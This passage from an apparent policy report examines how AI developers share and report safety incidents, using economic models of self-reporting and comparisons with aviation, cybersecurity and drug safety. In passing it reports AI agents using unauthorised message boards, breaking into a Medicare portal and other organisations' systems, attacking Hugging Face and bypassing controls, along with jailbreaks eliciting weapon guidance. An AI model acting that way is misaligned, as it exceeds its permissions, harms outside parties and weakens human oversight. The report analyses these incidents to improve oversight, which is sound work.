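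Finally, the audience may not react when information is withheld. For *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran laboratory experiments in which people were not suspicious enough of missing information, so those with poor results gained by withholding them. Alan Mathios's *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000) found something similar in American supermarkets. Before nutrition labels became compulsory, all the low-fat salad dressings he studied had them, and most of the fattier ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost market share once the law required labels, so shoppers had apparently not treated a missing label as bad news.

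Customers have less reason to care about dangers that fall on other people. Someone who buys a model for office work may not care much that one of the developer's experimental agents broke into a foreign government's server. Unravelling, in which firms disclose because customers assume the worst about those that stay silent, should therefore work best for faults that harm paying customers and worst for the dangers to outsiders that concern a regulator most.

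### System cards and safety frameworks

Developers began publishing system cards and safety frameworks before any law required them, which is the best evidence that disclosure can improve without a statute. A safety framework is a company's own plan for which dangerous abilities to test for and how to respond if it finds them. A developer also largely decides which tests its system card describes and in how much detail.

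California's SB 53 has since made part of this custom mandatory. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and those with revenues above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They can still change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Companies have used that freedom. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compares developers' practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did.

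In evidence collected around the end of 2025, the Future of Life Institute found only two commitments in developers' frameworks to share information with a government. Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information with authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

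### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and ways of poisoning training data
- threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with models
- "capabilities of concern", such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

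Under the agreement, a company may use the information it receives only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving safeguards, designing tests and planning for incidents. The agreement is voluntary and apparently does not require anyone to send information. Its full text is not public.

Outsiders also cannot tell how much the Frontier Model Forum's members share. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum's progress update of February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It says this supported efforts to make their models safer, but gives no figures and describes no particular case. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want companies to use the channel heavily, have asked for public information on how much they use it.

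The summer of 2026 was a natural test of the exchange. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. A warning about that would seem to fit under autonomous behaviour, and other members could have used it to search their own records. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's staff recognised the problem in time to send a warning, or whether they sent one. Several competitors disclosed their incidents only after the Hugging Face attack had made headlines, which suggests that publicity prompted at least some of their searches.

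The exchange also leaves out important companies, including xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers, which do not belong to the Forum, though the Forum plans to try sharing with non-members. Governments could set up a wider scheme. In October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot in which willing countries and other parties would agree on common categories of incident and exchange lessons, much as aviation does. He pointed out that businesses and governments that use AI models also see failures and near misses that no law requires anyone to report, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

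### Flaw reports from outside researchers

Independent researchers are another source of safety information, and most of them want to share it. They often find jailbreaks, some of which work across a wide range of harmful requests and on several companies' models. The AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how hard it is to report one. For flaws that could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route, through programmes that pay for reports. Researchers must be accepted into these programmes and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose flaws without its consent, even after it has fixed them.

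The researcher therefore takes on a legal obligation, while the company does not promise to act. The company also decides how severe the flaw is, often by criteria it doesn't publish. If the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model, the researcher may not be free to tell the competitor. Other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

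Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model is much better. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic. No statute required the programme, but Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model because of a cyber jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that external pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains why the company is much more open about cyberattacks than about biological weapons.

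One proposal is for an independent clearing house that would take in reports, grade them by one standard, tell every affected developer at once and allow publication after a limited period. Software companies have had something like this since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University began passing reports of flaws to the companies concerned. Under that process, no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process, though it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

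### The White House accord

The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 is the most prominent voluntary arrangement, but it deals mainly with controls inside each company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team and an outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes any problems.

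Under the accord, a company need not tell anyone outside what an auditor found, so the information moves from engineers to directors and no further. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which is the closest the accord comes to an exchange. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so one company's results may not be comparable with another's.

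The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". The newsletter essay *Incumbent Advantage* says the text is 308 words long and uses "should" throughout, and argues that the leading developers already had all four layers in place. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

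At their December meeting with the government, the companies also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If they publish those standards, outsiders will at least be able to compare them with what the companies do.

The government has not always been open about voluntary schemes either. In June, Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that they finished it by August, but that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework.

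### Scoring what companies disclose

If customers overlook silence, someone else can draw attention to it. Two groups of researchers publish scores that show which developers disclose least.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, rates companies on 100 indicators of how openly they describe their models, including the data and computing power used to build them and their effects after release. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The initial rise looked like evidence that public comparison leads firms to disclose more. The later drop does not necessarily mean that the same firms disclosed less, because the third edition added harder indicators and new companies. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company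 Midjourney scored 14.

The members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to lead. That would be partial unravelling, in which readers punish the worst scores but don't reward good ones enough to make full disclosure worthwhile.

The Future of Life Institute concentrates on safety. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected public documents and sent nine companies a 35-question survey. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

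| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | No |

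The four companies that did not answer the survey took the bottom four places. This is what we would expect from unravelling, where the worst performers keep quiet. But answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, and a company that doesn't answer gives the experts less to credit, so silence may lower a careful company's score too. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. The score also partly measures agreement with a political position, because another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

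No company did worse on information sharing than overall, and most did better. Developers seem somewhat better at describing their safety practices than at having good ones, at least in the experts' opinion.

The obvious weakness of published documents as evidence is that the companies wrote most of them. The institute cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. The evidence for the summer edition ended on 3 June 2026, 15 days before an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal and about a month before others attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI received the second-highest score in that edition and the joint-highest grade for risk assessment. Such an index can show that a company has published a plan for monitoring its agents, but not whether anyone reads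 the logs.

### The record of cyber-threat sharing

The United States has tried voluntary exchange on a much larger scale in cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removed most of the usual reasons for companies not to share technical signs of an attack. It protects companies that share under its terms from lawsuits, bars regulators from using the information to punish them, and exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests. The Department of Homeland Security built a free system, Automated Indicator Sharing, through which companies and government agencies exchange these signs automatically.

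The department's inspector general has audited the results several times. In 2020 the auditors found that the number of participants had grown but few contributed anything, and much of the information shared lacked the context recipients needed to act on it. *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024) reported that the number of threat indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. A major reason was that one federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns. The auditors also criticised CISA for having no plan to recruit and keep contributors.

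The act addressed much of the fear of punishment, yet most companies still preferred to receive information rather than supply it. This is evidence that fear of punishment is not the main obstacle. Each company benefits from others' warnings whether or not it sends any, while the sender has to do the work of preparing a useful one.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Automated Indicator Sharing passed technical data among organisations that mostly did not know one another, while the Forum has six members whose specialists can talk directly. These specialists can explain the context that a list of suspicious internet addresses leaves out. In a group that small, everyone would also notice a company that received information without sharing any. However, auditors could count what passed through the government's system, and nobody has published a similar count for the Forum.

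Congress soon added mandatory reporting to voluntary sharing. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, once the detailed rules take effect. The protections for voluntary sharing depend on Congress, which let them lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025.

### When rivals talk to each other

American antitrust law makes companies careful about what they tell competitors. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and firms that know one another's plans can limit competition without discussing prices. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical information, such as the signature of an attack, rather than prices, costs, output or strategic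 plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expressly exempted such exchanges from antitrust law.

Sharing a jailbreak looks much like sharing a software flaw, but telling a rival what an unreleased model can do is riskier. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate over capabilities, output, the pace of development or the timing of releases. Yet information about capabilities of concern is one of the three things the Forum's members agreed to share. A developer that warns others that its next model can carry out cyberattacks unaided also reveals its progress. The Forum lets members use such information only for safety, but an executive who has heard it cannot easily ignore it when planning the next release.

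The legal debate became more heated after September 2026, when Amodei called on developers to slow down together. He suggested that the government consider an antitrust exemption for safety cooperation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought no exemption was needed, according to the Greek report *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (InfoCom, 2026). Lehane also disclosed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

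By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). An agreement to slow down is much easier to challenge in court than an exchange of warnings, because a court could treat the agreement as a joint restriction of output. Existing safe harbours, which protect some joint research, only partly cover such agreements, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

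AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chair, meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from newcomers. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argued that real safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern.

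Voluntary exchange could also exclude smaller firms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, fears that the leading companies will use safety to set the rules for everyone else. Small firms could end up following standards based on incidents they never heard about.

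Officials could clear up much of the antitrust uncertainty without a new law. The Justice Department is reportedly considering updated guidance, and companies can already ask it in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks several contributors whether existing law is enough or clearer guidance is needed. Until there is guidance, company lawyers will probably approve exchanges about jailbreaks and hesitate over exchanges about unreleased models. A regulator could help with unreleased models, because a developer that reports to a regulator is not making an agreement with a rival. The regulator could then warn other developers without revealing whose model it was or when it was due for release.

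## Whether firms will report what harms them

A regulator can pass on a warning only if a developer has sent it one. A company that reports a dangerous failure may lose customers, delay a release or give evidence to someone who is suing it, whereas Hayek's shipper had no particular reason to hide a half-empty steamer. Whether the company reports anyway depends largely on what it expects to happen if it stays silent.

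### Why people send false messages

Leonid Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics for a theory that deals with this problem. In 1960 he described economic institutions as games in which people send messages to one another or to a "message center", and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome (Nobel Prize, *Popular information*, 2007).

A regulator that collects reports and acts on them works roughly like such a centre. Suppose it asks every developer how dangerous its newest model is and restricts each model in proportion to the answer. A developer gains by understating the danger, even if all the others answer honestly. This scheme lacks incentive compatibility, a property Hurwicz named in 1972. *Incentive Compatibility* (1989) defines an arrangement as having this property if no participant gains by breaking its rules.

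In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traced the difficulty to Paul Samuelson's work on public goods in the 1950s. If people pay for a public good according to how much they say they want it, each can save money by claiming to want it less. According to *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information* (1978), in most settings an arrangement designed to reach efficient outcomes gives someone a reason to misrepresent what they know.

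Some of these results depend on people being free to walk away. The Nobel Prize's account gives the example of Erika, who might sell her piano to Peter. Each knows only what the piano is worth to them, and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Erika asks for more than her value and Peter offers less than his, so even under the best possible arrangement they trade only if he values the piano at least 0.25 more than she does. They miss about 44% of the trades that would have benefited both. A reporting law removes the option to walk away, which is an argument for compulsion, but a firm can still break the law.

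Hurwicz criticised economists for often studying only the moves that the rules allow, although real participants also consider illegal ones. He defined successful enforcement as making illegal moves less attractive than legal ones. To enforce a reporting duty under this definition, a regulator must make hiding an incident less attractive to a developer than reporting it.

### What silence costs

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) model this comparison in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Someone who has caused harm can admit it and pay a sanction *r*. If they stay silent, the authority examines them with probability *p* and makes them pay a larger sanction *s* if it finds out. They confess if *r* is no greater than *ps*. If *s* is $100 million and the chance of an examination is 20%, silence costs $20 million on average, so a firm will confess if the sanction for confessing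 is $20 million or less.

The authority can set the penalty for confessing equal to the penalty a firm would face on average if it stayed silent. Causing harm then costs a firm as much on average as before, so the rule deters harm equally well, and the authority saves the expense of investigating firms that confess.

A slightly different version suits AI developers, because much of what they fear from a report is not a government sanction. Let *R* be everything a report costs the firm, including staff time, lost sales, delays and lawsuits. If the firm hides the incident and nobody finds out, it pays nothing. If someone does find out, which happens with probability *p*, it pays *R* anyway, plus a fine *F* for not reporting and an extra loss of reputation *L* for having hidden the incident. A firm that cares only about money reports when

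R < p(R + F + L)

or, put differently, when the chance of discovery is greater than R/(R + F + L). The amounts below are illustrative, in millions of dollars, apart from the legal maximum fines.

| Situation | R | F | L | Firm reports if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's maximum fine | 30 | 1 | 0 | 97% |
| New York's maximum for a repeat violation | 30 | 3 | 0 | 91% |
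| California's maximum fine, plus a scandal over the concealment | 30 | 1 | 60 | 33% |
| EU maximum fine, for a firm with a turnover of $20 billion | 30 | 600 | 0 | 5% |
| California's maximum fine, if a report costs only staff time | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 9% |

California's fine hardly affects a firm that expects to lose $30 million by reporting. For financial reasons alone, such a firm would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was at least 97%. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the state's legislators had considered a maximum fine of $10 million, which would have lowered that threshold to 75%. The EU's fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, and a fine of that size would lead a large firm to report even if it thought the chance of discovery was only 10%.

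Maximum fines can overstate or understate what a firm would pay. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that California's penalty depends on how severe the violation is, so a first offender might pay much less than $1 million. But the limit applies to each violation, and a company that hides an incident may also have made a misleading statement or broken its own safety framework, so its total could exceed $1 million. If a firm expects the European Commission to impose a tenth of the maximum fine, or $60 million, its threshold would rise from 5% to 33%.

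A scandal that costs a company $60 million has the same effect as a fine of that size. Concern for reputation may therefore provide most of the incentive to report in California, at least for companies whose customers would care. OpenAI's critics in Australia complained as much about its delay as about the break-in. But a company incurs *L* only if people learn that it knew about an incident and kept quiet, which is harder to establish than that the incident happened.

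The chance of discovery varies widely between incidents. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, so OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep it secret for long. But when an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's network, nobody outside sees it. Kaplow and Shavell note that some people fail to report because they know the authority is unlikely to catch them. A regulator that relies on small fines will therefore hear mostly about incidents that would have become public anyway.

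The cost of a report also depends on what other firms do. Hurwicz observed that someone who normally obeys the law may not find it worthwhile when everyone else is breaking it. Suppose that reporting costs a company $30 million if it is the only one to report, but $10 million if its competitors report too, because the news is no longer remarkable. With a fine of $1 million and a reputational loss of $10 million, reporting is worthwhile for a lone reporter only if the chance of discovery is above 73%, but the threshold falls to 48% when all report. If the chance is 60%, each firm does best by doing what it expects the others to do. A regulator might therefore need to push hard only once to move an industry from silence to reporting, because reporting would then sustain itself.

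Kaplow and Shavell's model also suggests where to look for hidden incidents. When they allow for several kinds of harm, the authority does best to focus its investigations on people who claim to have done nothing wrong, and not to investigate those who admit to the worst acts. The advice about silent firms applies well to AI, since a developer with no incidents on file may be careful, careless or dishonest. The advice about those who confess does not apply well, because the model assumes the authority learns all it needs from a confession, while a regulator who receives a report of an escaped agent still needs to find out why it escaped and whether others will.

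### The incentive not to look

A firm can also avoid the choice between reporting and hiding by never finding the fault. Suppose it is considering a safety test that costs *c*. The test has a probability *q* of finding a fault. Fixing the fault is worth *b* to the firm, but the firm will then have to report it, at a cost of *R*. The test is worth running when

q(b − R) > c

Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a fault that is worth $50 million to fix. If reporting the fault costs $30 million, the expected gain before paying for the test is 0.1 × (50 − 30), or $2 million, so the firm runs the test. If reporting costs $45 million, the expected gain falls to $0.5 million, which is less than the test costs, so the firm doesn't run it. The test stops being worthwhile when reporting costs $40 million. Above $50 million, the firm would refuse even a free test.

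Heavy fines for concealment can make this problem worse. Reporting a fault would cost the firm in the earlier example $45 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, hiding the fault under California's $1 million fine costs $4.6 million on average, so the firm runs the test, fixes the fault and tells nobody. A $600 million fine would raise the average cost of hiding to $64.5 million, so the firm would report any fault it found. To avoid having to report, it doesn't run the test, so the regulator still gets no report and the fault stays in the model.

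Real companies have other reasons to test. Customers want models that work, staff care about safety, and an undiscovered fault may later cause an expensive accident. The firms in this example would probably keep most of their tests and drop those that mainly detect risks to people outside the firm, which are the tests a regulator most needs.

The wording of a reporting law can encourage firms not to look for risks. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The California Legislature partly addressed this by requiring these companies' safety frameworks to describe how they assess such risks. But each company writes its own framework, so it can still decide how thorough its assessments are.

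Rules can discourage safety work in other ways. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety standard imposed only on companies that adapt a model can lead the original developer to put less effort into safety, because it expects those companies to make up the difference.

### Making tests compulsory

Lawmakers can require the test rather than leave the choice to the company. The company then pays for the test whatever the result, but it may still prefer to find nothing. If reporting a fault would cost the company more than it would gain by fixing it, the company does best with a test that satisfies the law and rarely finds anything. The tester who discovered the faulty tool questioned a low score, but a company that would have to report a high score has little financial reason to do the same.

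Compulsory tests therefore need minimum standards, or testers who do not share the company's interest in a favorable result. An outside auditor whom the company picks and pays may share that interest, as happened at the polluting plants in Gujarat.

Liability reduces what a company saves by not knowing about a fault, provided the company must compensate victims whether or not it knew. Suppose this liability raises the value of fixing the fault from $50 million to $80 million. Even with a reporting cost of $45 million, the test then has an expected gain of $3.5 million, which is more than its price. But such liability has little effect on incidents with no victims, and a disaster could cost more than the company owns.

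### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects firms that report promptly from some or all penalties. It lowers *R*, which helps with both problems, though not equally. If a safe harbour reduces the cost of a report from $45 million to $20 million, the firm in the example will run the test again. But if concealment brings a fine of only $1 million and no scandal, the firm will report what it finds only if the chance of discovery is above 95%. If the fine is $600 million, a 3% chance is enough. A safe harbour therefore seems to work best when combined with heavy penalties for concealment.

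Kaplow and Shavell's formula bases the discount for confessing on the chance of discovery. If that chance is 10%, a firm that confesses should pay a tenth of what it would pay if caught. They thought real discounts were often much too small.

American environmental law offers some evidence on when companies report their own violations. The Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through their own audits, disclose it within 21 days and correct it. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under this policy if the agency had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Both findings fit the model, in which companies respond to the risk of discovery and the penalty for disclosing.

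Too much leniency for firms that report incidents can make accidents more likely. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and reduces the chance of an incident from 20% to 10%. If a reported incident costs the firm $30 million, the precaution saves $3 million on average and is worth buying. If a safe harbour reduces that cost to $10 million, the precaution saves only $1 million and the firm would not buy it. Lawmakers can limit this effect by excluding reckless conduct and repeat offences from the protection.

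A government also can't stop customers from leaving once they hear about an incident, though it can waive its own penalties, limit lawsuits and keep reports secret. The US task force's proposal to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for a year would reduce part of *R*. The European Commission has said that a report on a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The assurance is also weaker than a safe harbour, because the Commission could still fine a developer for the failure that led to the incident.

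### Routine reports and shared benefits

Reporting can harm a company partly because the report stands out. If every developer has to report each quarter, outsiders learn nothing from the arrival of a report and can easily spot a missing one. Arnold and Llerena add that companies could anonymise and combine their reports, so that none suffers for finding a problem early. Regular reporting also requires a company to state whether it had any incidents. If it knows of one and reports none, it has made a false statement, which is usually easier to prove than a failure to disclose.

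Anonymity is harder to provide in a small industry. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so competitors and journalists might easily guess which company an incident in California's anonymised annual summary came from. The companies know this and will account for it when they estimate *R*.

An authority can also reward reporting instead of increasing the penalty for silence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it from others. The reports would cover near misses as well as actual harm, and only governments would see the commercially sensitive details. Some of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the proposal reflects at least some knowledge of what a developer might accept. In the example with a reporting cost of $30 million and a fine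 of $1 million, information worth $10 million to the firm would lower the threshold from 97% to about 65%. But a company could try to qualify with trivial reports, so someone would have to judge whether its contributions were useful.

### Employees who speak up

Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery, which affects a firm's decision more than a small increase in the fine does. Suppose 20 employees know about a hidden incident, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is about 33%, just enough to make the firm report in the example with the $60 million scandal. With 50 employees, it is 64%. Management can lower the chance of discovery by telling fewer people, but then fewer people can help fix the problem. In practice, employees' decisions are not independent, because one dismissal can deter a whole team from speaking up.

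These employees resemble the people Hurwicz called "intervenors", whose own ethical standards lead them to uphold the rules. He doubted that societies could rely entirely on layers of guardians, each watching the one below, and placed some hope in intervenors. He thought they were perhaps rare, "but not non-existent".

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for this or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and whistleblowers are entitled to monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report, according to Morrison Foerster.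 Latham & Watkins says that employees can sue a company that violates their rights, and recover their legal costs if they win.

These protections have gaps. Legislators dropped contractors from the bill, according to the Assembly's analysis, although contractors may do some of the testing. The law does not protect reports to foreign governments, journalists or outside evaluators. The danger reported must also meet the law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. An engineer who had wanted to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in could not have counted on this law. Older Californian law protects employees who report violations of other laws to public bodies, but an engineer would first have to work out whether the agent's behaviour violated one.

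Paying whistleblowers might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The same share of California's maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is little compensation for a researcher who may lose a well-paid career.

### What pilots report

Aviation has the best-known system for collecting people's reports of their own mistakes. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

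The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots and has no airline to protect, took over collecting the reports.

Through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send NASA descriptions of what went wrong. Analysts read each report, call the reporter if they need more detail, and then remove everything that could identify the reporter. The FAA's rules forbid it to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes. The FAA also waives fines and suspensions for people who report a violation within ten days, if it was inadvertent, revealed no lack of competence, and was their first in five years. It can still record that the violation took place.

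NASA has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The program's design explains much of this success. A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude knows that radar probably recorded it. Sending a report takes little time and protects against suspension, so the pilot has good reason to send one. In the model's terms, the chance of discovery is high and *R* is close to zero.

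NASA warns that the reports cannot show how often an event occurs, because people choose whether to report. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but nobody can say how much of that is due to the reporting system, since aircraft, training and air traffic control improved too. The system also does not replace compulsory reporting, and airlines must still notify the accident investigators of any crash.

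### What doctors and drug companies report

People may fail to report safety problems even when they have little to fear from reporting. Many countries ask doctors to report suspected side effects of drugs, which usually poses little risk to the doctor, since the suspicion falls on the drug. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006). In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. Among studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

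The simple model predicts this failure. If both *F* and *L* are zero, a firm or a doctor never gains by reporting, however small *R* is, unless discovery is certain. Doctors who do report must have other motives, such as concern for future patients. Elena Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2009) reviewed studies of why doctors don't report and found that the reason cited most often was ignorance, particularly the belief that only severe reactions need reporting, followed by lethargy. Removing punishment from AI reporting could therefore leave a regulator with very few reports if reporting is tedious and brings no benefit.

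Drug manufacturers resemble AI developers more closely, because they are companies with a legal duty to report and a product to protect. In the United States they must pass on reports of serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, the same period California gives AI developers. Paul Ma and colleagues (2015) examined about 1.6 million such reports and found that roughly 10% missed the deadline. Companies were more likely to be late when the patient had died. A death may take longer to investigate, but the model would also lead us to expect delay when a report is especially damaging.

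That record is still much better than the doctors', which suggests that a legal duty on companies, with staff whose job is to comply, can produce large numbers of reports. But the comparison is not quite fair. Hazell and Shakir counted side effects that nobody had reported, while Ma and colleagues could see only reports that eventually arrived, so their figures leave out any that manufacturers never passed on.

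Researchers can estimate how many side effects doctors fail to report by counting the side effects in patient records. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI. An auditor with access to a developer's logs could draw a random sample, count the events that the law required the company to report, and check how many it reported.

### How AI developers differ

A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, and the FAA can remove that fear with a rule. An AI developer mostly fears customers, courts and competitors, so a regulator's promise of immunity protects it from less of what it fears. There are also enough pilots for one who files a report to remain anonymous, while a detailed report about an unreleased model might identify its developer at once.

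AI developers have some advantages over doctors in reporting incidents. They have automatic records, engineers who can search them and compliance staff who can fill in forms, so lethargy is a poor excuse for not reporting. But the same resources help them calculate whether a report would harm them. Doctors who don't report a rash have probably forgotten or been too busy, but a company may have consulted its lawyers before deciding not to report an escaped agent.

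The closest equivalent of the pilot is the engineer who sees an agent bypass a control and stop just short of causing harm. A body without enforcement powers could collect reports of these near misses directly from engineers, while their employers kept the legal duty to report serious incidents. Copying NASA's immunity would not be enough, because pilots need protection from the regulator, whereas engineers mainly need it from their employer, who can dismiss them and may be able to identify a report's author from the few people who saw the incident.

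## Whether reports from many firms add up to a picture of risk

Even if developers and their engineers do report, a company will usually understand its own incident better than any official who reads about it. The official's advantage is being able to compare that report with reports from other companies.

### What pooled reports can show

Several reports together can reveal a common cause. If a testing contractor makes a mistake, each of its customers sees one odd event and looks for the explanation in its own systems. Someone with all the reports can notice that the same contractor appears in each.

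Pooled reports can also reveal a danger that is too rare for one company to detect. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives one of the few published rates. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Another company with the same rate that reviewed 10,000 runs would have a 65% chance of finding no break-ins, and might conclude that its tests were safe. The chance that five such companies would all find none is only 12%.

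Comparison also shows where companies' standards differ. When two developers have almost the same incident, one may publish it while the other decides it isn't worth mentioning, and each decision can look reasonable to someone who sees only that one.

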